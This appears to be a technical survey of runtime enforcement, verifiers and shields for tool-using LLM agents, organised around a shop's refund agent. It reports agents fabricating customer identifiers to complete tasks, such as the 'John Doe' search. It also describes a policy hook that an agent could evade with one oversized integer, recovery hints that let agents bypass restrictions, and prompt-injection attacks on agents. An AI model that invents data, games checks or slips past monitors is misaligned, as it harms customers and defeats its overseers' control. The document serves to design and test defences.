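An episode counted as a safe success if the agent completed the task and an audit script found no violation. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed, then the safe success rate, in percent.

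| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

In the table, safe success was between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and no version with a verifier did worse. These figures do not support Dantas and colleagues' summary that enforcement reduced the safe success rate. The "tax" in the title refers to extra computation, since the agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Much of that increase has little to do with refusals, because these agents call the model for planning and verification even when the verifier approves everything.

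The 94% figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the retail tasks, where safe success stayed below 1%. Invented identifiers probably explain most of this gap, because the audit found made-up or untraceable identifiers in 93.7% of that model's retail episodes. In one, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. According to Sah and colleagues, the search gave it access to an account, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

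That example came from an agent without a verifier, but a verifier might not have helped. The verifier's prompt required it to approve every search for a customer's ID, because the agent needs these searches to identify anyone. The verifier could therefore catch most of the violations it was looking for but miss the most common one.

The audit may also have been too strict. Its definition covers identifiers "not grounded in retrieved environment state". If the script applied this literally, it would have flagged an order number that the customer typed correctly.

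Sah and colleagues define the recovery rate as the share of episodes with at least one intervention that still end in success. GPT-OSS-20B recovered from safety rejections in 32% of 25 airline cases and in none of the three retail cases. The agents failed most tasks even without a rejection. Among all episodes with a verifier, the success rate was 21.3% when nothing went wrong, 18.7% when the only problem was a rejection, and 7.7% when the agent also ran into tool errors.

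The agents rarely got stuck on one call, and more than 95% of rejections were followed by a proposal that the verifier accepted. Only 28 episodes reached the third rejection, at which point the action was let through. Ending those episodes instead would have changed the result of just one. However, getting a proposal accepted after a rejection seldom led to a completed task.

### Why Agent-C had the opposite result

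On the same benchmark, Kamath and colleagues reported perfect compliance and higher safe success with Agent-C. The two studies probably differ most in what they counted as a violation. Agent-C's rule for reading an order does not check where the name or email address in the customer search came from. Agent-C would therefore accept a trace in which a guessed name happened to match the owner of the order, which the audit by Sah and colleagues would reject.

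Agent-C checks actions with database lookups and a solver, while the other study used a small language model to check them by reading the conversation.

Model size explains less, because Agent-C also raised the safe success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model. However, the agents in *The Verifier Tax* completed at most 29% of tasks, even counting those completed with violations, so no checker could have made their safe success rate high.

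Finally, Agent-C never runs a call it has rejected. The other system eventually does, but this happened too rarely to affect the comparison much.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A checker can raise safe success if the agent is capable of the task and the checker's rules cover the violations the agent commits.

### Evidence from the second half of 2026

Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of *The Verifier Tax*, and later studies differ from it in the benchmark, the checker or both. The closest is *LEANGUARD*, in which Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 tasks from τ²-bench. Their checker is an ordinary program written in Lean, a language that can also verify proofs. They proved that its verdicts always match the meaning of the policy's formulas.

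Each model attempted every task with no guard, with a guard that reported only that the refused call had not run, and with a guard that also gave the broken rule and a hint.

| | No guard | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | – | 983 | 719 |
| Refusals followed by the same call, refused again | – | 30% | 22% |
| Refused actions later carried out correctly | – | 5.5% | 9.1% |

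When refusals included the rule and a hint, task success was not significantly lower than without a guard. No forbidden call ran with either kind of refusal. A language model judged the episodes against the full written policy and flagged 6.5% of those with hints. Even if every flagged episode had completed its task, more than 60% of tasks would still be safe successes by that judge's standard, compared with at most about 5% in *The Verifier Tax*.

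The 9.1% recovery rate is low partly because it is defined more narrowly than the rate in *The Verifier Tax*. It counts a refused action as recovered only if the agent meets the missing requirement and then carries out the action. In more than half of the 1,613 policy refusals, that would have been wrong or impossible because the action was forbidden outright, the agent had already done it, or only the customer could use the tool the agent had called. A good response to a forbidden refund is to explain the policy, but this measure does not count that as a recovery.

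*Reason Less, Verify More* reports that program-based checks raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on τ²-bench's airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. The improvement was almost the same in a second test with new random seeds. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though in a single test. Refusals help here because the tools would otherwise carry out the forbidden change and ruin the task.

In the same study, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same refusal on one task and failed all five attempts. The check on baggage changes was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals. No hint can help an agent recover from a mistaken refusal, so the shop should review a sample of refusals before blaming the agent.

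The best evidence on stronger models comes from programming tasks. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on computers with restricted access to the network and files, and limited privileges. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, and a blocked action produced only an ordinary system error.

Under the strictest policy, success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and cost rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in cost. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, so the agents tended to keep working instead of stopping early. Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the policy, which could account for up to 8 points of the loss. Unexplained refusals still hurt the performance of more capable models. The experiment doesn't show how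 these models would respond if the refusals were explained.

### What to put in a refusal

The content of the message seems to matter more than the interruption. *FIRE (2026)* compared messages that addressed a specific mistake with sham messages that interrupted the agent about as often. Agents passed 17 of 28 attempts with the specific messages, 12 with a general request to reconsider, 10 with the sham messages and 11 with no message. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the smaller share of repeated calls in *LEANGUARD*.

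For the PayPal refund, the checker could return:

```
refused     issue_refund, order 4821, to PayPal
norm        N2
reason      PayPal is not the original payment method
permitted   the original card, or gift card 77
next step   ask the customer which one to use
```

A program can find a permitted alternative for some refused actions. Sankar and colleagues took 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument and had Lean search for a similar call that the policy allows. It found one for 88 of them, along with a proof, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the change was to send the refund to the original payment method.

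The alternative is the refund that the PayPal customer has declined, so the checker should offer it without carrying it out. In *LEANGUARD*, a customer's confirmation applies only to the exact call that the customer saw, so a changed refund needs a new confirmation. The search for alternatives ran after the episodes had ended, so its effect on agents is still untested.

*From Denial to Detour (2026)* warns that a hint about how to recover from a refusal can also lead an agent to bypass the restriction that caused it. The checker should therefore suggest only actions it would allow, and check the agent's next call as strictly as any other.

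The shop also needs to limit how many times the agent can try again, and an action must not be approved just because the agent has reached that limit. *Organizational Control Layer (2026)* describes a test in which selling agents get one chance to revise a rejected draft. The feedback leaves out the buyer's secret price limit, and if the revision is also rejected, the agent takes no action in that round. With the paper's proposed control layer, 42 of 50 episodes included a successful revision and ended in a valid agreement. The shop could send the refund agent's case to an employee after a second or third refusal.

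### Checking where identifiers come from

A clear refusal does not help if the checker fails to detect an invented identifier. Dantas and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed checked whether the identifiers an agent supplied were genuine.

Sah and colleagues propose, but did not test, a gate that refuses any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call. Applied literally, this rule would prevent the refund agent from starting, because the customer has to supply the email address for `verify_identity`. *MuninAI (2026)* describes a research assistant that uses a more practical version, flagging any identifier that appears in neither the user's input nor an earlier tool result.

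The shop can be more precise by naming the permitted sources for each argument:

| Argument | Permitted source | If the source is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Email address in `verify_identity` | The customer's messages | Ask the customer |
| Order number in `read_order` | The customer's messages | Ask the customer |
| Payment identifier in `issue_refund` | The order record or the customer's list of gift cards | Look it up |
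| Amount in `issue_refund` | The order record, or a calculation from it | Calculate it again |

This would stop the search for "John Doe", because the customer never gave that name. It would also stop the agent from using a payment identifier that appears only in a customer's message.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security (2026)* gives a procedure for tracing a value:

1. Look for an exact match in the user's input or a list of trusted constants.
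2. Look for an exact match in a field of an earlier tool result.
3. Look for a source that the agent has clearly transformed, such as a date in another format.
4. If the source is still unclear and the argument carries authority, as a payment destination does, treat the value as untrusted.
5. For other arguments, ask a language model, and treat the value cautiously if the model is unsure.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents (2026)* uses a directory to resolve values given as descriptions, such as "my manager". If the directory has no entry for a description, one version of the system blocks the call and another asks the user to confirm.

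A program should trace each value to its source wherever it can and leave a model only to compare the two, because language models are poor at finding a source in a long record. *Judges Follow the Reference (2026)* tested four model judges on correct and incorrect arguments. When the judges had to find the source in the record themselves, they scored a correct value above an incorrect one only 40% to 49% of the time, no better than guessing. When the test showed them the source, they did so at least 98% of the time.

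Exact matching is less reliable for short values. A refund amount of "5" will match something in almost any conversation, so the checker has to look only in the field where the amount belongs.

An agent can pass a check of its final message without doing anything useful. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models questions about program code and tested whether every name in the answer had appeared in a tool result. An answer that names nothing passes automatically. When they told the models to use only retrieved evidence, more answers passed, but most of the additional passes were refusals to answer. This is harder to do with tool calls, because a refund, for example, has to name an order and a payment method.

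Tracing an identifier also doesn't replace the ownership check, because a caller who reads out a stolen order number has supplied it in the permitted way.

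## When the world changes after the check

Every check relies on facts that were true when the checker read them. Suppose a customer wants a refund for order 4821, which cost 60 euros, and the agent's plan has passed the check against all four norms. The plan is to verify the customer, read the order, refund the original card, notify the customer and close the case. Before the agent finishes, the bank might close the card, a colleague might refund the same order, or the notification service might fail just after the refund.

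| Event | Mask or check on the whole plan | Mask rebuilt for each call | Runtime check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank closes the card | Misses it | Misses it, unless the shop can look up the card's status | The same; the agent finds out when the payment provider rejects the refund |
| A colleague refunds the order first | Misses it | Detects it if the colleague acts before the shop builds the mask | Detects it if the colleague acts before the lookup |
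| The notification service fails after the refund | Misses it | Can block `close_case` after the failed call | Can refuse `close_case` after the failed call |

A mask or check on the whole plan misses all three events because it finishes before the first call runs. A mask that the shop rebuilds for each call uses slightly older information than a runtime check, because the model writes the call after the shop builds the mask.

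### A card that closes after the plan has passed

A refund to a closed card breaks no norm, because the card is still the original payment method. The runtime check allows the call, but the payment provider rejects it. If the agent then carried on with its plan, it would tell the customer about a refund that never arrived.

The usual repair is replanning. The model writes a new ending, such as offering a gift card, and the checker verifies it before the agent continues. As with a plan made in stages, the check must carry over any duty still owed. Here the rejected refund leaves N3's automaton in the "notification owed" state, so the new ending must still include a message to the customer.

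Checking the few remaining calls takes almost no time, so most of the delay comes from the extra request to the model. The agent can avoid that request whenever its plan already allows for the result.

### An order that changes between the check and the refund

A checker can be right about an order and still allow a refund that it should have refused. Suppose a norm limits total refunds to the price of the order:

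| Time | Refund agent | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00.0 | The checker finds that nobody has refunded the order and allows 60 euros | |
| 12:00:00.2 | | Refunds 60 euros |
| 12:00:00.5 | The refund tool pays 60 euros | |

The shop has now paid 120 euros. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks that each needed at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that in 56 of the tasks, one call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. These are opportunities for the problem to occur, so the count does not measure how often it causes harm.

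Agents are particularly exposed because the model needs time to interpret each result before it makes the next call. In the messaging tasks, the gap between two calls averaged 1.70 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong cut it to 0.07 seconds by combining pairs of calls into single tools. They also tried rewriting the user's request, but this only reduced the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53. Their monitor, which relied on tool descriptions, detected only 14% of the agent's vulnerable plans.

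A fused tool makes a collision less likely, but another process can still act within the remaining 0.07 seconds. Fusing the wrong pair also does harm: a tool that read the order and paid the refund in one step would pay before the model had seen the order. The shop should instead join the checker's lookup to the payment, which it can do in several ways:

- **Locking.** The checker locks the order before reading it and releases it after the refund, so the colleague's program has to wait. The agent should not hold the lock while the model is writing or the customer is typing, and the lock must expire if the agent crashes.
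- **Checking inside the transaction.** The refund tool reads the order, tests the limit and records the refund in one database transaction. The database must isolate transactions strictly enough that the colleague's refund cannot slip in between.
- **Checking again at commit.** The checker notes that the order is at version 17, and the database accepts the refund only if the order is still at version 17. The colleague's refund has raised it to 18, so the database rejects the agent's refund and the checker tests the call again. Nobody has to wait, which suits a shop where collisions are rare.

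These methods protect only data in the shop's own database. The payment provider keeps separate records, so the shop should reserve the 60 euros in its database before asking the provider to pay. An agent that uses other people's websites can't lock them, so it can only check as late as possible before it acts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the same gap is common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its action.

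A stronger solver does not help with this problem. For example, Agent-C's guarantee depends on Kamath and colleagues' assumption that no other process changes the tools' data.

### A notification service that fails after the refund

A call to `notify_customer` satisfies N3 as the shop wrote it, even if the call fails. To make sure the message goes out, the shop has to replace `notify` with `notified`, which holds only when the service confirms the message. With this change, an agent that has paid a refund cannot close the case during an outage. It hasn't broken N3 yet, but all its attempts to comply fail.

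The checks allowed the refund because the trace *could* continue with a confirmed notification. Whether it does so depends on the service as well as the agent. A stronger check would ask whether the agent can comply whatever results it gets. In symbols, where ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for all":

```
Agent-C:         ∃ calls     ∃ results :  the trace satisfies every norm
Stronger check:  ∃ strategy  ∀ results :  the trace satisfies every norm
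```

Computer scientists treat the stronger check as a game in which the agent and the environment take turns. The agent chooses a call, and the environment chooses its result. The environment is everything outside the agent's control, including services, colleagues and customers. A strategy is a rule that chooses the agent's next call based on what has happened so far. It wins if the norms hold whatever results the environment chooses.

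If the service may stay down forever, no strategy can guarantee N3 once the agent has paid a refund, because every notification could fail. In that case the trace breaks N3 if the agent ever stops, and the customer never gets the message even if the agent runs forever. The agent could guarantee N3 only by never paying a refund.

The shop can solve this by changing the norm. Suppose the agent has another tool, `escalate`, which puts the case in an employee's queue, and N3 becomes:

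```
G( refund → (¬close U (notified ∨ escalated)) )
```

The agent now has a winning strategy, which is to try the notification and escalate if it fails. This works only if escalation can't fail, so the shop should keep the queue somewhere more dependable than the notification service, such as the order database. The new norm is also weaker, because it guarantees only that the customer or an employee learns of the refund. To keep the agent from escalating every case, the shop can count an escalation as satisfying the norm only after a notification has failed.

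### Computing which calls are safe

A program can calculate in advance which calls keep a winning strategy available. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea for hardware. A shield is a small component that corrects the outputs of a larger design, such as a traffic-light controller that must never give both roads a green light. Unlike Schneider's monitors, the shield can't respond to an error by halting, because the lights must always show something. It always needs a correct output ready, and it should change the design's outputs as little as possible.

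Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied shields to agents that learn by trial and error. They combine the norm's automaton with a model of the environment, so that each position in the game records the state of both. The calculation then works backwards:

1. Mark every position where the agent has broken the norm as unsafe.
2. Mark a position as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment can respond in a way that leads to an unsafe or dangerous position.
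3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more positions.
4. Treat all other positions as safe. In each one, permit only the calls that lead to another safe position whatever the result.

Suppose the shop gives the agent at most three calls after a refund to meet its duty to notify. The table shows the result if only a confirmed notification meets that duty, and if escalation does too.

| Position | Only a notification counts | Escalation also counts |
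|---|---|---|
| Duty open, no calls left | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Duty open, one call left | Dangerous | Safe; the shield permits only `escalate` |
| Duty open, two calls left | Dangerous | Safe; the shield permits anything except `close_case` |
| Duty open, three calls left | Dangerous | Safe; the shield permits anything except `close_case` |
| Before the refund | Safe, but the shield refuses `issue_refund` | Safe; the shield permits `issue_refund` |

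In the middle column, a notification attempted with one call left may fail and use up that call. This makes the preceding call unsafe too, and so on back to the refund, so the shield refuses the refund even though the breach would come three calls later. If escalation counts, the shield doesn't restrict the agent until its last call.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Once its valve opens, it must stay open for at least three seconds, letting in up to 2 litres per second. The shield stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since the tank might overflow before the valve can close. They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, allowing the action could lead to a breach whatever the agent did next.

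Shielding is a method for deciding which actions to block. A developer can use it before the agent chooses, to give the agent a list of safe actions as a mask does, or afterwards, to replace an unsafe action as a runtime filter does.

### What a shield needs

The limit of three calls turns N3 into a safety property, the kind of norm that classical shields handle. A shield that enforced only N3a, the safety part of the original norm, would allow a refund during an outage and then block `close_case` until the outage ended. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that a shield can also ensure some "eventually" properties under extra assumptions, such as that the agent keeps exploring different actions. The shop would also have to assume that the service recovers. Even with a limit on calls, a language-model agent may stop, and then the program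 that runs it has to call `escalate`.

The backward calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game. The water tank game has 602 positions. The automata for N1, N3 and N4 have 36 combined states, and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the card is open and whether the notification service works, raise the total to at most 576 states. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though some real applications may need far more.

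Building the model is harder. Someone has to list every result that each tool can return, and the guarantee covers only those results. TempestPy, the tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), automates the calculation, but its users still have to model the environment in the language of the model checker PRISM. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a fallback action, such as landing a drone, for when a result missing from the model takes the agent outside the safe positions. The refund agent's fallback could be to escalate.

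A model can also include too many possible failures. If any service in the model can fail at any moment, including the employee's queue, the agent has no safe way to pay a refund.

A probabilistic shield avoids this by accepting small risks. It permits an action if the probability of a breach within a set number of steps would stay below a threshold, provided the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that the wind could blow off course. With a threshold of zero, the drone learned to take a long detour around a building. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it flew between buildings, learned faster and earned a higher reward than with no shield.

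If each notification attempt failed independently 10% of the time, three in a row would fail after only one refund in a thousand. But outages last, so one failure makes the next more likely, and the real risk could be much higher. The threshold also applies to each step separately, so an agent that repeatedly takes a permitted risk can exceed it over the whole run.

### Shields for language-model agents

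*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a game-based shield for agents that follow written company procedures. In its example, a travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking and forbids flights of less than 500 kilometres. Language models translate the manual into temporal formulas and rules about call arguments, then revise the translation until it gives the right verdicts on sample traces or they reach a limit on attempts. A program turns the formulas into a game. At each position, it marks calls as unsafe if they break a rule or make a later breach unavoidable, and as progressing if they help to fulfil an open duty.

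The shield blocks unsafe calls and recommends calls that make progress. It also keeps the agent from ending the run until a booking has succeeded, so a failed attempt does not count. With a hosted model, the shield adds its advice to the tool results. If it can access the model's probabilities, it can also mask the tokens of unsafe calls and raise the probability of calls that make progress. The developer builds the shield once for each manual and can reuse it for every task. In tests covering eight domains, small open-weight models with the shield complied better than proprietary models without it.

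This shield probably guarantees less than a classical one. Anand and colleagues define a call as safe if a compliant complete trace still exists after it, the same condition Agent-C checks. In the travel example, every booking attempt could fail, so no agent can guarantee a booking against a hostile environment. The shield still lets the agent proceed, which makes sense only if bookings normally succeed in the end. For the refund agent, such a shield would be a good reminder to notify the customer, but it might still allow a refund during an outage.

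Some systems share the name but use a different method. *ShieldAgent* (2025) describes a guard that looks up the relevant history and checks each action against a set of rules, which is ordinary runtime enforcement.

### Plans that allow for surprises

A shop without a full model of its tools can build the most likely surprises into the plan. After `issue_refund`, one branch handles a confirmed payment and another offers a gift card if the provider rejects the customer's card. After `notify_customer`, a second pair of branches closes the case or escalates it. If the plan checker finds every branch compliant, the plan is a winning strategy against the results it lists, and the agent can react to them without another request to the model. But each added surprise makes the plan larger, and the agent must still replan after any result the plan does not cover.

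The agent can also plan only one or two calls at a time, which control engineers call receding-horizon control. Each plan then relies on recent facts, which is how RoboGuard could block the robot's second plan.

The drawback is that a short plan may stop just before a dead end. For example, a two-call plan that reads the order and pays the refund does not include the notification, so checking the plan cannot reveal that the notification service is down. The shop can prevent this by requiring every short plan to end in a position that the backward calculation has found safe.

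### When stopping midway does harm

An agent that replans has to pause, and sometimes the pause does harm. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a jacket, and the agent cancels the original order before placing the new one. If the new order fails and a checker then halts the agent, the customer has no jacket on the way and is worse off than before.

A compensating action reverses the effect of an earlier step, in this case by reinstating the original order. Database engineers use the term "saga" for a sequence in which each step has a compensating action. If a step fails, the program runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. The shop has to define these actions in advance and make them safe to repeat, because they can fail too. The checker also has to permit them. If a norm forbade reopening cancelled orders, for example, the agent could not undo a half-finished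 exchange.

Some steps can't be undone, such as sending a message or giving order details to an impostor. The agent can only make amends afterward, as N4 requires with its report. A plan should therefore leave irreversible steps until after the steps most likely to fail. In the exchange, the agent may not need compensation if it places the new order before cancelling the old one.

Compensation would be a poor response to a failed notification. The agent could try to take the refund back, but the customer is entitled to the money, and a late message does less harm than a missing refund. Reversing the payment would not satisfy N3 either, because the trace would still contain a refund without a notification. Escalation leaves the money with the customer and assigns an employee to send the message.

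## Choosing and combining the checks for a given agent

The shop can choose a placement for each norm separately by asking five questions about it. The first three determine which check the norm needs, and the last two determine which other checks are possible.

1. Can a finite prefix violate the norm? If so, a checker can usually refuse the call that would complete the violation. If not, the agent breaks the norm by stopping too soon, and a program outside the agent has to act when the case ends. A prefix can violate each of the 15 practical agent policies that Xavier and colleagues evaluated, so most norms probably get a "yes" here.
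2. Does the verdict depend on values known only at run time? If so, the decisive check has to run at each action, because a check on the whole plan finishes before those values exist.
3. Can anyone undo a breach? If not, the checker has to block the call, and it also has to refuse when it can't reach a verdict. If so, a warning or a later repair may be enough.
4. Does the agent write a full plan? If so, a plan checker can find missing or misplaced steps before any money moves. If not, the shop can ask for a plan at the point where the first irreversible step comes up.
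5. Are the model's token probabilities available? If so, a mask can prevent some forbidden calls before the model finishes writing them. If not, the shop can still leave tools out of the request and list the permitted argument values.

### The answers for the refund agent

| Question | N1: verify before reading | N2: refund destination | N3: notify after a refund | N4: report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
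| Can a prefix violate it? | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent closes the case | No |
| Run-time values? | Whether verification succeeds | How the customer paid | Whether the message goes out | Whether the verification was valid |
| Can anyone undo a breach? | No, the agent has seen the order | Only if the provider can reverse the payment | Mostly, with a late message | Mostly, with a late report |
| Does a plan help? | It shows the order of calls | It shows where the destination comes from | It shows whether a notification follows | Hardly, since nobody plans the breach |
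| Does a mask help? | It keeps out `read_order` | It limits the destinations | It keeps the plan from ending early | Hardly |
| Decisive check | Refuse the call | Look up the payment, then refuse | Refuse `close_case`, and notify if the agent stops | Search the stored trace, then report |

These answers lead to a design with four layers:

1. Before each request to the model, the shop's program leaves out forbidden tools and lists the permitted payment identifiers. A shop that runs its own model can use a mask for this.
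2. Once the agent has read the order, it writes a plan for the rest of the case. A checker tests every branch against N2 and N3.
3. The program holds each call, looks up the current facts and refuses any call that would break a norm for good.
4. When the case ends, or the agent stops or crashes, another program reads the stored trace. It sends any missing notification, hands the case to an employee if that fails, and files any report that N4 requires.

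| Layer the shop drops | What it loses |
|---|---|
| Tool list or mask | No protection, but the agent proposes more calls that the third layer has to refuse |
| Plan check | Early warning, for example when the plan pays a small refund first and so blocks a larger one |
| Check at each call | Protection for N1 and N2 whenever verification fails, the order changes or the agent leaves its plan |
| Program at the end of the case | N3 whenever the agent stops after a refund, and N4 whenever the agent doesn't report by itself |

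The shop can therefore drop the first layer to save work, and the second if its cases are short, but it needs the other two. He et al. measured something similar when they added the parts of their system one at a time on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Unverified plans led to 13 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 27 with a Gemini model. Verifying the plans reduced these only to 10 and 24. After they also added reusable sub-plans and a runtime monitor, no violations remained, and the share of tasks completed without a violation had risen from 46% to 60% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 32% to 62% with the Gemini model. They never ran the monitor without plan verification, so the experiment doesn't show how much a plan check adds once a monitor is in place.

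The third layer also needs a rule for when the checker is down. The program should then refuse `read_order`, `issue_refund` and `close_case`, but still allow `notify_customer` and `report_breach`. Refusing every call would protect N1 and N2, but it would also stop the agent from notifying a customer who has just received a refund.

### Where to install the runtime check

A policy that works in one part of the software may do nothing in another. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that can intercept calls in the agent's own program, in a gateway in front of the tools, in a network proxy, or in a coding agent's hook. All four send their requests to the same policy service. The other three points' decisions matched those in the agent's program in all 1,865 comparisons where they could carry the test case.

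As configured in the tests, calls through the tool gateway had no network destination attached, so the service treated a rule listing permitted destinations as "not applicable" and allowed the calls. The same could happen to a shop that installed N2 at a point where the request doesn't include the payment method.

The hook had a different fault. It failed to process any argument containing an integer of 2⁵³ or more, and so never contacted the policy service. The hook then refused the call if the operator had chosen that setting. By default, it let the call through without recording a decision, and only a counter of missing records went up, so an agent could escape the policy by including one very large number. Shaw built and tested the system alone, so other products may have different faults, but the default setting is worth checking in any of them.

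### VeriGuard: a policy verified once and used for every call

The layers above keep verification and monitoring apart. *VeriGuard* combines them by verifying a program in advance and then using that program as the monitor. It works in five steps:

1. A language model turns a written rule into a Python function that permits or refuses an action, and into formal conditions that the function must meet.
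2. Another step looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. Without a user, it picks the most plausible reading.
3. The model writes tests, runs them and corrects the function until it passes or reaches a limit on attempts.
4. Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets its conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises its work.
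5. At run time, a language model extracts the function's arguments from the agent's data, and the function gives the verdict.

For N2, the shop would want proofs of two conditions:

```
sound:      allow → (destination = original ∨ destination ∈ gift_cards)
complete:   (destination = original ∨ destination ∈ gift_cards) → allow
```

A function that refuses every refund meets the first condition, so the shop needs the second as well. The proof covers every possible order, which no set of tests can do. But it doesn't show that the conditions express the shop's policy, so *VeriGuard* relies on a person to check them. It also doesn't show that the arguments are correct, so the shop should fill these in from its database instead of having a model extract them. For N1 and N3, the shop also has to supply the state of the norm's automaton as an argument, because a single call isn't enough to determine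 whether either norm is violated.

The researchers tested the method on a benchmark in which attackers try to manipulate agents, for instance with hidden instructions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 51.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.1% of its tasks. With the verified policy, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. A language model that judged each action directly also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 40.2% of its tasks. The generated function therefore interfered less with legitimate work than the language model judge did.

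The proof had no measurable effect on the attack success rate. A first version of the policy had already reduced it from 53.5% to about 10%, and validation and testing brought it to zero before formal verification. The proof could still be useful, because an attack outside the benchmark might exploit a case that the tests missed.

What happened after a violation made more difference:

| Response to a violation | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
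|---|---|---|
| End the task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the whole action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

For the refund agent, the last row means refusing the PayPal payment and telling the agent why, so that it can replan the rest of the case.

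### What late checking costs in retries

A plan check that finds a violation has to wait for another plan. How often this happens depends on the length of the plan. Suppose a plan has n steps, and each step violates a norm with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

```
probability that a whole plan is clean     (1 − p)^n
average number of whole plans needed       1 / (1 − p)^n
average cost of retrying step by step      1 / (1 − p)   plans' worth of text
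```

If each step of a 12-step plan has a 5% chance of violating a norm, 54% of plans have no violations, so the model must write about 1.9 plans on average to get one. At 20%, only 6.9% have no violations, and the model must write 14.6. If a checker instead tests each step as the model writes it, and the model rewrites only the steps that fail, it writes the equivalent of 1.05 plans on average at the 5% rate and 1.25 at the 20% rate.

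Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* that checking a text as it is written can require far less generation than checking only finished texts. In their example, a model writes D digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the all-zero text is acceptable. If whole texts are rejected until one passes, the model generates D · 2^D digits on average. If each digit is checked and regenerated when wrong, the average is 2D. For 12 digits, that is 49,152 compared with 24.

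Much of the extra writing replaces good steps that were thrown away. A plan checker can avoid this by reporting the first bad step, keeping everything before it and having the model rewrite the rest. The model then writes an average of n + p/(1 − p) · n(n + 1)/2 steps.

| Method | Plans' worth of text at 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the whole plan | 1.9 | 14.6 |
| Keep the steps before the first violation | 1.3 | 2.6 |
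| Retry each step | 1.05 | 1.25 |

The arithmetic leaves out several things, some of which favour the plan check. One is that a counterexample should improve the model's next attempt. If it lowers the violation rate from 20% to 5% after the first failure, the model needs to generate 2.7 whole plans on average instead of 14.6.

A drawback of checking step by step is that the model can reach a dead end, where no continuation is acceptable. Botta and colleagues' proof requires a checker that recognises whether an unfinished text can still become acceptable. A checker that looks only for violations so far may let the model reach a dead end, so they also study a method that erases the last few tokens and writes them again. An agent can revise a plan this way, but it can't erase a refund it has already paid. Retrying each step can also distort the plan, as a mask does.

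Violations are not independent either. An agent may handle some customers' requests easily and misread the policy for others. Suppose half the cases have no violations and the other, more difficult half have a 10% violation rate per step. The average rate is still 5%, but the model needs an average of 2.3 whole plans per case instead of 1.9, because the difficult cases take 3.5 each. A limit on attempts then sends mostly difficult cases to employees.

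The violation rate also depends on how many norms apply at once. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) gave language models planning puzzles with one to ten rules about order and forbidden states. In a block-stacking puzzle, OpenAI's o3 found the shortest valid plan for 76% of problems with one rule, 30% with three, 10% with seven and none with ten. If each rule had independently multiplied the success rate by 0.76, the figures for three, seven and ten rules would have been 44%, 15% and 6%. Each level had only 30 problems, so chance could explain much of the difference between these figures and the actual results. A plan that followed every rule but was one step too long also counted as a failure. Even so, a shop that adds a norm should measure the violation rate again.

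### A simple account of delay

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of delay. Suppose the agent makes 12 calls of 50 tokens each, the model takes one second to write each call, and masking takes 13 microseconds per token plus 10 milliseconds to prepare each new grammar, as in XGrammar-2's tests. For the runtime check, Shaw measured median times of 39.5 milliseconds in the agent's own program, 43.9 in the hook, 54.7 in the network proxy and 91.8 in the tool gateway, all on one laptop.

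| Placement | Source of the delay | At 5% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Every token, and a new grammar for each call | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Plan check, whole plan rewritten | Every extra plan | 10 s | 163 s |
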